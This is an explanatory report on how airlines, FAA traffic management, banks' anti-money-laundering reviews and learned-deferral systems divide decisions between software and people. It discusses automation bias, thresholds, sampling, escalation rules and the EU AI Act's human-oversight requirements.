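The new arrangement saved fuel, but less than the airlines' computers predicted. The researchers examined five months of one airline's data on 267 regular flights, each defined by its route, departure time and aircraft type. Of these, 94 routinely burned more fuel than predicted. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce only about 13 such flights. On about 20 of the 94, the excess was larger than the entire saving the airline expected from choosing its own route. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison assumes the airline's fuel predictions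 were otherwise unbiased.

They then followed flights from Los Angeles to Dallas to find out why. Airlines filed a shorter route that passed north of a restricted military area in New Mexico. When too many aircraft were due to arrive from that direction around noon, traffic managers moved some of them back to the standard southern route in mid-flight. This happened on 39% of the observed flights that left at one particular morning time. The airline had expected those flights to burn 3.5% less fuel than on the standard route, but they burned 0.4% more.

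The FAA had let dispatchers choose routes but hadn't shared its knowledge of where traffic would build up. Under management by permission, dispatchers had picked up some of that knowledge by asking. One dispatcher compared filing routes under the new system to "shooting ducks in the dark", and another complained that nobody was learning anything because there was no feedback. A company that lets an AI system act unless someone objects may lose the same source of learning, since the system no longer receives the reasons people would have given for refusing. Smith and colleagues propose giving airlines regular reports on where their planned routes failed, and a way to discuss the causes with traffic managers afterwards, rather than going back to individual approvals.

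Management by exception also makes it hard to know when to intervene. Dekker and Woods describe this dilemma in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, which studied proposals to turn air traffic controllers into managers of exceptions. A controller who steps in early may overrule a crew that had the situation under control, but waiting leaves less time and fewer options.

A procedure for flights leaving New York avoids some of these difficulties by having the airline decide in advance what is acceptable and leaving the final choice to someone with current information. On busy evenings, one high-altitude sector used to fill up, and traffic managers would stop all departures, often for about 45 minutes. Under the new procedure, airlines approve two altitudes for certain short flights and load enough fuel for either. They can exempt any flight for which the lower altitude would be unsuitable. Shortly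 before departure, a traffic manager who can see the congestion chooses an altitude and asks the crew to agree.

### Thirty pilots and a poor suggestion

In the Miami case, the person making the decision didn't have the information. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested what happens when the information is on the screen and a computer also proposes an answer. They recruited 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying and gave each of them one of three versions of a planning tool, so there were ten pilots in each group:

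- With the sketching version, pilots drew a new route point by point, and the computer worked out its fuel use, arrival time and best altitudes.
- With the request version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these functions, but it also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case began.

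Every pilot worked through the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. All of them involved a flight with thunderstorms ahead.

| Number of pilots out of 10 who | Sketching | Request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the computer's northern route (case 1) | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Chose the more efficient northern side (case 2) | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Chose the computer's poor eastern route (case 3) | 1 | 3 | 4 |
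| Chose the northern side, as the computer did (case 4) | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of the storm, but six of those who sketched their own route stayed further from it. They had to pick each leg separately, so they zoomed in on where the direct route passed close to the forecast storm and began to consider what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the others looked at the computer's complete route on a national map and thought it looked fine. Both routes were reasonable, so the difference did no harm.

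The computer did better in the second case. Four of the pilots who sketched chose a route to the south, where headwinds added about 8 minutes to the flight and 3% to fuel use. Three pilots in that group hadn't looked at the wind map.

The researchers designed the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, to expose a flaw in the software, which treated weather forecasts as certain. The software's first suggestion was an eastern route between two severe storms that could easily have merged. A western route was safer. One pilot in the sketching group chose the eastern route, compared with three in the request group and four in the automatic group.

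Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that four times as many pilots accepted a poor plan in the third case, but with groups of only ten, that means four people instead of one. If the version of the tool made no difference, a gap at least that large would still arise about 30% of the time. The third case is therefore weak evidence of how much an automatic suggestion increases bad decisions. The first case is stronger evidence that the tool changed how pilots planned, because the difference between the groups in that case is very unlikely to be due to chance.

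The pilots' spoken comments also help explain the third case. Nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five in the sketching group and three in the request group, so these nine were not trusting the suggestion blindly. Several pilots in the automatic group planned the western route, saw moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end, and rejected it for that reason alone. They then returned to the eastern route without examining it as closely. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

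Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. Pilots seem to have fallen back on the suggestion when they found a fault in an alternative. Telling pilots to check for alternatives wouldn't prevent this form of automation bias.

Making people do all the planning themselves isn't a reliable solution either. The one pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route picked the best-looking next point at each step, without comparing the two sides of the storms as a whole. Another pilot sketched a path around the entire storm system that used 24% more fuel than the western route.

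The researchers suggest that the computer should show the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them. It could also warn about routes close to developing weather, or leave them out. They caution that pilots might then focus on the displayed routes and miss a better one. The fourth case is a reason to let people build their own plans as well. The northern route saved about 3 minutes and 2% of the fuel, but a third of the pilots preferred to go south because the storm was drifting north-east, and there was no objective standard for deciding which choice was right.

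Layton, McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning* (1993). *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith and colleagues, 1997) draws on both experiments and concludes that seeing a suggestion early in their own evaluation can affect how people assess the situation and compare the alternatives. A poor suggestion can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

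### AI route advice at Alaska Airlines

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines now receive suggestions of this kind every working day from Flyways, software made by Air Space Intelligence. Flyways combines data on traffic, wind and weather to predict conditions along a route, and alerts the dispatcher when it finds an improvement. The airline operates about 1,500 flights a day and estimates that Flyways saves it roughly a million gallons of fuel a year, according to *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026). Delta and United also use the company's technology.

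Alaska Airlines first tried the system for six months from mid-2020. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* reports that the software found a better route for 64% of flights. Dispatchers accepted 32% of its suggestions, according to Aerospace America. If each of those flights had one suggestion, dispatchers followed the software's advice on about 20% of all flights. The acceptance rate stayed at around 30% after the airline adopted the system in 2021, according to Popular Science.

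Dispatchers who reject two suggestions out of three are evidently not approving everything automatically, but the rate doesn't show whether they reject the right ones or how carefully they check the ones they accept. A dispatcher may turn down a route because she has weather information that the software lacks, or because she has no time to study the route.

In Layton's automatic group, for example, pilots followed the computer's suggestion, or at least went the same way round the storm, in 30 of 40 decisions (75%) across the four cases. If all of them had rejected the one poor suggestion, the rate would have fallen to 65%. An observer with only those two figures might have thought the lower rate meant that pilots were making less use of a good tool. To judge the dispatchers at Alaska, an airline would need to know how both the accepted and the rejected routes would have turned out, particularly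 on days when the forecast was wrong.

Fuel savings are a separate question, and figures for them depend on an estimate of what a flight would have burned on another route. The Los Angeles flights show how an expected saving can disappear once controllers respond to traffic. Flyways accounts for predicted traffic, unlike the airlines' planning software in the 1990s, so it may avoid some of those losses.

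### From one airline to the national airspace

In 2026 the FAA announced an $875 million contract with Air Space Intelligence to build a system called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories). Rose reports that the FAA wants to predict congestion and prevent it with small adjustments to schedules and routes. The agency's head, Bryan Bedford, says that none of its facilities currently has a unified view of the whole national airspace. The lack of such a view is a good argument for the project. Dispatchers in the 1990s chose inefficient routes because they couldn't foresee bottlenecks, and a shared prediction could give airlines and traffic managers the same information.

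Sceptics doubt that software for advising airline dispatchers can scale up to the world's busiest and most complex airspace. The case studies from the 1990s support part of their concern, because a national system has to do more than find efficient routes. A dispatcher can choose whatever suits their airline, but the FAA must also share out limited space among competitors. When snow leaves an airport with one runway, for example, every airline has a reason to de-ice its aircraft early and join the queue. The queue can then become so long that some aircraft need de-icing again, at a cost of $1,200 to $1,500 each in the 1990s. Smith and colleagues argue that such situations need a neutral referee. Software in that role would need fairness rules that software advising a single airline doesn't.

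A bad prediction from a national system would also affect more flights. At Alaska, a poor suggestion affects one flight, and a dispatcher and a captain must both agree before it departs. A national system that was overconfident about a storm's path could propose poor routes for many flights at once, to people who were all looking at the same forecast.

FAA officials say SMART will assist controllers and won't replace them. Its safety will depend partly on whether controllers see a proposed route before they assess the traffic themselves, and on whether the proposal takes effect if they don't respond.

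## How do banks escalate suspicious transactions?

US law requires banks to watch for transactions that may hide the proceeds of crime and to report them to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury. Software first flags suspicious transactions, and people have traditionally made every decision after that. Bank staff who report a customer for suspected money laundering usually never learn whether they were right.

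### From alert to report

Suppose a café owner deposits $9,400, $9,600 and $9,500 in cash on three days of one week and then wires $28,000 abroad. Banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting a larger sum to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. The bank's monitoring software, which applies fixed rules and sometimes a statistical model to every account, raises an alert.

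A first-level analyst checks whether the alert has an innocent explanation by looking at the rule that triggered it, the surrounding transactions, the customer's line of business and any earlier alerts. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes three possible outcomes: the analyst dismisses the alert, keeps monitoring the customer, or escalates the alert into a case for investigation. She may dismiss an alert about a café, for example, if the café ran a stall at a festival that week.

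If she escalates it, a more experienced investigator examines linked accounts and the people who received the money. The investigator may also ask the owner where the cash came from. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) reports that regulators confirmed in September 2026 that banks may ask such questions, as long as they don't reveal that a report exists.

The decision to file follows a legal test, set out in section 1020.320 of title 31 of the federal regulations (eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*). A bank must file a suspicious activity report on a transaction of at least $5,000, adding related amounts together, if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect any of the following:

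- The money comes from crime, or the transaction is meant to disguise that it does.
- The customer designed the transaction to evade the reporting rules.
- The transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is unusual for this customer, and the bank has looked for a reasonable explanation and found none.

The test specifies a transaction amount but not how likely wrongdoing must be, so each bank has to decide how much doubt counts as suspicion. A bank may also report cases that fall outside the test.

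| Situation | Deadline |
|---|---|
| The bank has identified a suspect | 30 calendar days after it first detects facts that may justify a report |
| The bank has no suspect | Up to 30 more days to identify one, 60 in total |
| The matter is urgent, such as laundering still under way | Telephone law enforcement immediately, and also file on time |

In urgent cases, banks supervised by the FDIC, the federal deposit insurer, must also call its regional office. According to the regulators' examination manual, the 30 days start when the bank's review gives it reason to suspect something. An automated alert doesn't start them by itself, so the time it spends waiting in a queue generally doesn't count. The manual calls for a prompt review but sets no fixed number of days for it.

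The bank keeps the report and its supporting documents for five years and must not tell the customer about the report. The law protects the bank and its staff from liability for reporting. The government then decides whether to investigate, and the bank decides whether to keep the account open.

### What regulators changed in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks they could stop doing several things the law had never required. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that transactions near $10,000 don't require a report unless the bank has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the rules. The café owner's deposits therefore warrant a closer look, but their size alone doesn't require the bank to file a report.

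The guidance also covers customers whom a bank has already reported. Banks have no duty to review every such customer again. The idea that they do grew out of FinCEN's suggestion in 2000 to file again at least every 90 days if the suspicious activity continued. A bank that still follows that suggestion files its first report by day 30, ends the 90-day period on day 120 and files the next report by day 150.

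A bank that decides against filing a suspicious activity report doesn't have to record why. If it chooses to, a short statement is usually enough. FinCEN said it wanted to stop banks from spending resources on work that gives law enforcement no critical information. But a bank that keeps no reasons for its closed alerts will find it harder to check its analysts' judgement later or train a model on it.

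In April, FinCEN (2026) proposed a larger change, which was still not final in late 2026. Under the proposal, once a bank has properly set up its anti-money-laundering programme, regulators could take certain actions against it only for the most serious failures in running it, and would have to consult FinCEN first. According to JD Supra's *FinCEN's Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*, FinCEN accepts in the proposal that banks can't detect and report every illicit transaction. Jones Day's *Modernizing AML/CFT* (2026) adds that using innovative technology would count in a bank's favour when FinCEN considers a penalty. The Federal Reserve proposed matching rules in July.

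The proposal does not change the reporting test or its deadlines. K2 Integrity, a consultancy, lists changes to suspicious activity reports among the reforms still to come. Penalties remain large. In August 2026, FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million for wilful violations, the largest penalty FinCEN has imposed on a broker-dealer.

### How many alerts become reports

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In 2017, those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. Among the institutions that tracked law enforcement's responses, a median of 4% of reports led to follow-up. If both rates held across all the institutions, law enforcement would follow up on about one alert in 600.

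Neither rate measures how often flagged activity is actually money laundering (the positive predictive value). A bank files on suspicion, so a report doesn't prove that anyone laundered money, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. The first rate does show that analysts spend most of their time on alerts they end up closing.

### Sampling on both sides of the line

A bank can reduce the work of reviewing alerts by raising the thresholds in its monitoring rules, but it needs to know which suspicious transactions it would miss. It knows how its alerts turned out, but nobody has looked at the cases that didn't trigger an alert. This is an example of the selective labels problem, in which the existing decision system determines which outcomes are available for judging it (D'Amour, 2025, *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*).

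Banks deal with this by having analysts review a sample of cases just above the threshold and another just below it, known as above-the-line and below-the-line testing. New York State has required the banks it supervises to keep reassessing their threshold values since 2017. Suppose a rule flags customers who wire at least $20,000 abroad within a week of depositing cash, and the bank tests it on one quarter's cases:

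| Amount wired | Alert? | Cases | Reviewed | Worth reporting | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 or more | Yes | 400 | 400 | 24 | 24 |
| $20,000–24,999 | Yes | 600 | 200 | 4 | 12 |
| $15,000–19,999 | No | 1,500 | 300 | 6 | 30 |
| $10,000–14,999 | No | 4,000 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

From the alerts alone, the bank would estimate that 36 of 1,000 are worth reporting. It might raise the threshold from $20,000 to $25,000, which would save 600 reviews and lose about 12 reports. The sample below the threshold shows that the rule already misses about 30 reportable cases between $15,000 and $20,000. The yield in that band is 2%, the same as between $20,000 and $25,000, so each report would take 50 reviews in either band. If the bank considers 50 reviews per report worthwhile, it should lower the threshold to $15,000, and otherwise it should raise it to $25,000.

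The estimates are rough because reportable cases are rare. If a sample of 300 contains six, the 95% confidence interval for the whole band is about 11 to 65. If a sample of 400 from the lowest band contains none, there could still be as many as 30 among that band's 4,000 cases. The analysts also shouldn't know which side of the line a case came from, or they may dismiss the lower ones because the software did.

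Money launderers also react to thresholds, unlike a patient's potassium level. Someone who knows that banks report cash above $10,000 will deposit $9,500, so cases just under a known threshold can be more suspicious than those just over it. Sampling near the threshold can't reveal a scheme that uses hundreds of transfers far below any threshold. To find such schemes, a bank needs a random sample of all its accounts or information from outside, such as from other banks. *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* (Pape, 2026) reports that FinCEN clarified in June 2026 what banks may share with each other to stop scams.

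### The "crying wolf" argument

The economist Előd Takáts argued in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that heavy penalties for missed reports can make the reporting system less useful. A bank is rarely certain about a transaction. If it fails to report one that turns out to be laundering, it may pay a fine, whereas an unnecessary report only means extra paperwork.

Suppose a report costs $500 to prepare, and a bank expects to pay $50,000 for each laundering transaction it fails to report. The bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being laundering. If the expected penalty rises to $500,000, the threshold drops to 0.1%. This is the same calculation as Chow's rule, except that the bank doesn't pay for the time of the people who read its reports.

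Suppose investigators can look into 100 reports a year and can't tell which are the strongest. If banks file 200 reports and 60 of them concern real laundering, the investigators will find about 30 launderers. If heavier penalties lead banks to file 2,000 reports, of which 80 are real, the investigators will find only about 4, even though the banks have reported more launderers. In the extreme case, a bank that reports every transaction gives the government no information about which ones to investigate.

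Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report. The fee would make banks bear some of the cost of reading the reports, much as a surcharge on reviews does for those who request them when reviews are rationed.

He found the US evidence consistent with his model. By FinCEN's count, reports from banks and similar institutions rose from about 288,000 in 2003 to 567,000 in 2006, while regulators imposed some unusually large penalties. Better software or more crime could also have contributed. Low rates of follow-up are also consistent with the model, and they aren't limited to the US. Europol's *From Suspicion to Action* (2017) found that only about 10% of suspicious transaction reports in the European Union led to further investigation, a share unchanged since 2006.

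The argument for wide reporting is that investigators search a database of reports, often for someone they already suspect, so a report that nobody read when the bank filed it can become useful years later. In a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies by the US Government Accountability Office, published in 2020, more than 72% of staff said they had used reports under the bank secrecy law to investigate crimes between 2015 and 2018. Those include reports of large cash transactions as well as suspicious ones. Many reports together can also reveal a pattern that no single bank could see. In September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN used 33,904 reports to trace about $12.7 billion in suspected investment scams run by overseas scam centres.

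This is good evidence that the database is valuable, but it doesn't show that its weakest reports are. Takáts's argument is about those reports, which a bank files only because it fears a fine. A search engine reduces the work that irrelevant reports create, but someone still has to read the results. The 2026 proposals may test this argument. If regulators penalise only serious failures and Takáts is right, banks should file fewer reports and investigators should use a larger share of them.

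### Assigning alerts to fraud analysts

A bank also has to decide who reviews its alerts. Machine learning has made more progress with fraud than with money laundering, partly because a bank usually finds out when it has been defrauded, which gives a model correct answers to learn from. In laundering cases, the only answers are often the analysts' own past decisions, so a model trained on them learns what the bank tends to report.

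*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a system for a team of fraud analysts with different strengths and limited time. Most earlier methods needed every analyst's answer on every training case, but a bank normally has only one analyst's answer per case. DeCCaF therefore trains one model on the whole team's past decisions, with the analyst's identity as an input, to predict whether a particular analyst would get a case right. A separate classifier estimates the chance of fraud. A solver then assigns alerts in batches, within each analyst's workload limit.

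Assigning the batch together matters because taking cases one at a time can waste the best analyst. Suppose two analysts have room for one alert each, with these invented chances of being right:

| | Analyst A | Analyst B |
|---|---|---|
| Alert 1 | 95% | 90% |
| Alert 2 | 90% | 60% |

If a system assigns alert 1 first, A gets it as the better analyst, and B gets alert 2. The expected number of correct decisions is then 0.95 + 0.60 = 1.55. Giving alert 1 to B and alert 2 to A raises it to 0.90 + 0.90 = 1.80.

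The researchers tested DeCCaF with nine simulated analysts on synthetic bank account applications generated from real ones. The analysts and the classifier each had to take about a tenth of the alerts. The table gives the average cost per 100 alerts at the stricter of two alert thresholds, counting a missed fraud as 1. "One-vs-all" is the earlier fix for miscalibrated deferral, adapted to pass a case to the next-best analyst when the best one has reached capacity.

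| A missed fraud is as bad as | Refuse every flagged application | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 wrong refusals | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 18 wrong refusals | 4.79 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 3.5 wrong refusals | 23.95 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |

Across both thresholds, DeCCaF's costs were 6% to 15% below those of one-vs-all. In the top row, however, it did no better than random assignment. The simulated analysts in that setting were so cautious that they missed fraud in only 0.3% of alerts. With 2,900 past decisions per analyst, DeCCaF had about nine missed frauds each from which to learn which frauds each analyst tends to miss. The equal shares are also artificial, because a real bank could let the classifier handle any number of alerts.

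A larger simulation, *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), gave a less favourable result. It created 50 synthetic analysts, some biased against older customers or easily swayed by the model's score, and varied the team's capacity and absences over 300 scenarios. The simplest method refused the 5% of applications with the highest fraud scores, sent the next-highest to analysts at random and accepted the rest. With the full team, its losses ranged from 746 to 768, compared with 918 for the model alone. Predicting each analyst's errors did worse than this simple method, with losses of 765 to 790. It helped only when every analyst on the team had simpler habits, such as relying on few features of the case.

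The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few frauds to estimate each analyst's errors well. Dividing the data among 50 analysts instead of nine also leaves less on each one. A bank with a large team and high turnover should probably start by assigning cases randomly to qualified analysts, then check whether a learned method does better.

FiFAR also shows that redistributing alerts among analysts cannot catch fraud the model fails to flag. At the chosen threshold, the fraud model flagged 57.9% of the frauds in its validation data. In the ordinary workflow the researchers describe, the bank would accept the remaining 42% automatically, without review by any analyst.

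Learned assignment can also be unfair to the analysts. If the system keeps sending the hardest alerts to the most skilled analyst, her measured accuracy will fall and her colleagues' will rise. Alves and colleagues propose regularly giving everyone some randomly chosen cases to provide a fair comparison and fresh data for retraining.

### AI agents in alert review

Banks have begun to use AI agents for the review itself. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says that agents halve the time it takes to research alerts about fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). Research time is easier to measure than whether the right alerts become reports. Other systems work on later steps, such as preparing a suspicious activity report. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) does this with a planning agent that calls on specialised agents, for example to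 check transfers to high-risk countries.

Designers agree more on which alerts people should handle than on how well AI agents handle the rest. *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) describes a system for digital financial platforms in which staff shift towards oversight and handling exceptions. Bretton AI (2026), a company that sells such agents to banks, likewise assigns first-level reviews to agents and complex investigations to people.

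In December 2026, Bretton published a test of 14 leading models doing first-level reviews without its product. Each model worked on 79 cases and passed a case only if it made the right escalation decision and left an accurate, defensible record (Randall, 2026, *Can AI spot AML red flags?*). The best model, Gemini 4 Argon, passed 43% of cases. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 37% and GPT-6 Astra 34%.

To pass, a model had to make the same decision as human analysts and produce an adequate record. On average, the models made the same decision 65% of the time, but only 28% of attempts met both requirements. The law doesn't require a record for alerts that a bank closes, so the pass rate is stricter than the legal minimum. The 65% is more worrying. For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions came from poor judgement rather than mistakes about the data, so better access to records would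 fix only a minority of those errors. In cases with ten or more counterparties, the average pass rate was 13%.

Bretton has a commercial interest in showing that general-purpose models aren't enough. The answer key consists of human decisions, and every model failed the same 24 cases. Some of those cases may be hard, but competent analysts may disagree about others.

Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they raised unnecessary ones. An investigator who receives an unnecessary escalation can close it, but nobody sees an alert that the agent wrongly clears. A bank should therefore treat the agent's decision as a second threshold and also sample the alerts it clears. Suppose an agent clears 7,000 of 10,000 alerts, and an analyst checks 300 of the cleared ones and finds no mistakes. The true error rate could still be about 1%, or 70 alerts. If 4% of all alerts deserve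 a report, those 70 would be more than a sixth of the 400 reports the bank should have filed.

Better evidence for each decision can make the analyst's check faster. Torres and colleagues require a language model to cite a document for every important claim and to list evidence against its recommendation. They then change one fact, such as removing a high-risk counterparty, and check whether the recommendation and its reasons change accordingly. On synthetic alerts, 98% of the citations were valid, but the system scored much lower on deciding what to escalate, with an F1 of 0.62. F1 combines the share of necessary escalations that the system finds with the share of its escalations that are necessary, so a system with 62% on both would get this score. An analyst who checks only the citations won't notice when a well-cited recommendation is wrong.

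## What do organisations' rules contain that learned deferral leaves out?

A standard learned-deferral system gives each case to the model or the expert, whichever is more likely to be right. The rules of hospitals, airlines and banks also cover what happens when the expert is late, doesn't answer or makes a mistake. The table compares standard learned deferral with the NEWS2 score in British hospitals and the US rules for releasing a flight and for reporting suspicious transactions.

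| | Learned deferral | Hospital triage | Airline dispatch | Bank compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Estimated chances that the model and the expert are right | Points for vital signs, plus staff concern | Two people's judgement of whether the flight is safe | Software alerts, then an investigator's suspicion |
| Who sets the threshold | The designer, through costs and training data | A national working group | Regulators set the test, and the captain and dispatcher each apply it | The law sets the test for reporting, and the bank sets its alert thresholds |
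| Hard triggers | None unless the designer adds them | One extreme reading, or any concern | Either person thinks the flight is unsafe | Cash above $10,000 in a day requires a separate report |
| Time limits | None | National intervals for observations; each hospital sets its response times | Both sign before departure | 30 days to report, or 60 without a suspect |
| If nobody responds | Not considered, because the expert always answers | Frequent observations continue | The aircraft stays on the ground, but one already flying continues | No report goes out, and the bank is in breach after the deadline |
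| Record | Past cases with the expert's answer and the correct one | Observation chart, with reasons for not acting on a score | Signed release, and the captain's decisions in an emergency | The report and its evidence, for five years |
| Who answers for the result | Not specified | The nurse for calling, the medical team for assessing | The airline, with the captain and dispatcher jointly responsible for the release | The bank |

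### Hard triggers

An overall confidence score can hide low confidence in one important field. Suppose an AI system reads an invoice with ten fields and is 99% sure of nine of them but only 60% sure of the bank account number. Its average confidence is 95.1%, so a rule that sends invoices to a person below 95% would let the payment go ahead. A hard trigger on the account number would send the invoice to a person regardless of the average.

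A designer who adds a hard trigger assumes that every case with that feature is worth reviewing. If the AI's confidence were perfectly calibrated for those cases, and the designer had weighted the harm from errors correctly, the ordinary cost-based rule would already hand over every case worth reviewing. Hard triggers are therefore most useful where the AI's confidence is unreliable, perhaps because such cases are rare, or where an error would do far more harm than usual.

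A badly placed trigger can add a lot of work for little benefit. In *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues studied the single-reading trigger that the Royal College of Physicians later downgraded. Using almost 943,000 sets of observations from Portsmouth's hospitals, they found that the trigger would have added 87 calls a day, or nearly 1,000 calls for each extra patient whose deterioration it detected.

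The researchers still saw a case for hard triggers at more extreme values. They suggest setting each trigger at the value where the risk is similar to that of a total score of 5. An AI designer could use the same method. However, the Portsmouth data may understate the danger of single readings. Staff could call for help whenever they were worried, and they may have rescued some patients because one reading looked alarming.

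*NEWS2 versus a single-parameter system to identify critically ill medical patients* compared the two systems in 1,586 patients in the top two triage categories at one emergency department. The single-parameter system, which triggers on a single reading, was more strongly associated with death and with critical care in the department than any NEWS2 cut-off, but every option predicted these outcomes poorly. A hospital should test a trigger on the patients it will apply to.

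A hard trigger also needs reserved capacity. A trigger added to the queueing system from Saketos and colleagues would fail whenever the queue was full, unless the designer kept places free for it.

### Two people who can each stop a case

Under eCFR's *Responsibility for dispatch release*, either the captain or the dispatcher can stop a flight by refusing to sign its release. Suppose that each of them catches 90% of unsafe flights and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones:

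| Rule | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 10% | 5% |
| Either can stop, independent judgements | 1% | 9.75% |
| Either can stop, identical judgements | 10% | 5% |
| Both must agree to stop, independent judgements | 19% | 0.25% |

If their judgements are independent, the chance that both miss an unsafe flight is 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. A safe flight leaves only if neither objects, and the chance of that is 0.95 × 0.95, or 90.25%. If they always judge alike, the second person changes nothing. Real pairs usually fall in between. If the second person catches half of the unsafe flights the first one misses, 5% of unsafe flights get through.

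Whether a second person is worthwhile depends on how common unsafe cases are. If 10 of 1,000 cases are unsafe, one person would miss 1 on average and wrongly stop about 50. Two people checking independently would miss 0.1 and wrongly stop about 97. The second person therefore prevents 0.9 misses but adds 47 false stops, or about 52 for each miss prevented, and also has to spend time checking every case.

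Banks combine two judgements in the opposite way. An alert normally becomes a report only if the first analyst escalates it and the investigator then agrees that it is suspicious. This saves the investigator's time and reduces unnecessary reports, but a case is missed if either person wrongly dismisses it. With the same invented figures, the pair would miss 19% of the cases that deserve a report. A designer who adds a second reviewer must therefore specify whether one objection is enough or both reviewers must object.

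Standard learned deferral can't represent either arrangement, because its loss depends only on the answer of whoever receives the case. A designer who wants the AI and a person to check the same case, with either able to stop it, has to build that rule separately and measure how often the two make the same mistakes.

### When nobody answers in time

If a handoff has a deadline, the rule must include a default action for cases nobody has reviewed by then. In the system from Saketos and colleagues, the AI's answer stands when the queue is full, so the system may release answers it would otherwise have sent for review.

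A cautious default can cost less. Suppose that an error costs 20 and that a review costs 3 in total, 1 for the expert's time and 2 for the errors she is likely to make. Half of all handoffs get no answer by the deadline. The system can then let the AI's answer stand or take a cautious action, such as asking a patient to come in, at a cost of 5. If waiting does no harm and an unanswered handoff takes up none of the expert's time, the expected costs are:

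| AI's chance of being right | AI settles the case | Handoff, then the AI's answer stands | Handoff, then the cautious action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |

The cautious default is better for the first case and the AI's answer is better for the second. At a confidence of 0.75, both have an expected loss of 5, so a system could use a different default above and below that threshold.

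The default also affects which cases are worth handing over. If the AI's answer stands when no expert responds, the threshold remains 0.85, because an unanswered handoff is no worse than settling the case immediately. If the system always takes the cautious action instead, the threshold drops to 0.80. Where delay does harm, the designer must count that harm against every handoff.

A cautious default creates even less unnecessary work if someone can quickly reverse it. According to guidance from the Royal College of Physicians, hospital staff who have assumed that a patient's confusion is new can check by asking a relative or colleague whether the patient is more confused than usual.

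### What learned methods do better

Fixed rules often use rank as a substitute for skill. The NEWS2 thresholds specify how senior a doctor must be, but not how often that doctor is right about similar patients. A learned system can estimate this from past decisions and send two cases with the same overall risk to different people.

It can also use a different error cost for each case. In the fraud system designed by Alves and colleagues, a missed fraud of $50,000 could count for more than one of $500. The system applies analysts' workload limits when it assigns cases, not when it trains the model, so a manager can change the rota without retraining anything. Explicit costs also give people something specific to dispute. With the Portsmouth analysis, doctors can ask whether detecting one more patient is worth nearly 1,000 calls, a trade-off that the original points system left implicit.

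Newer methods include some of the practical limits that the standard system ignores. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) presents a method that learns during use what each person or model is good at, while keeping within each one's capacity limit. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) adds the expert's accumulated workload to the decision. In its example, a hard case goes to the expert while she has enough mental capacity, but to the AI when she is severely fatigued. That may be the better of the two choices, but a hospital would also want the option of calling another doctor.

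A designer can combine the two approaches by applying hard triggers first, letting a learned rejector allocate the remaining cases and setting a default for those that nobody reviews in time.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act adds duties for the companies that build high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14, in the text published by the European Commission, requires the builder to make effective human oversight possible. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for anomalies, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also have the powers described earlier to override and stop the system.

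These duties do not yet apply. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the product laws in Annex I. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national bodies to assess compliance. A system on the market by the relevant date generally falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Builders and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

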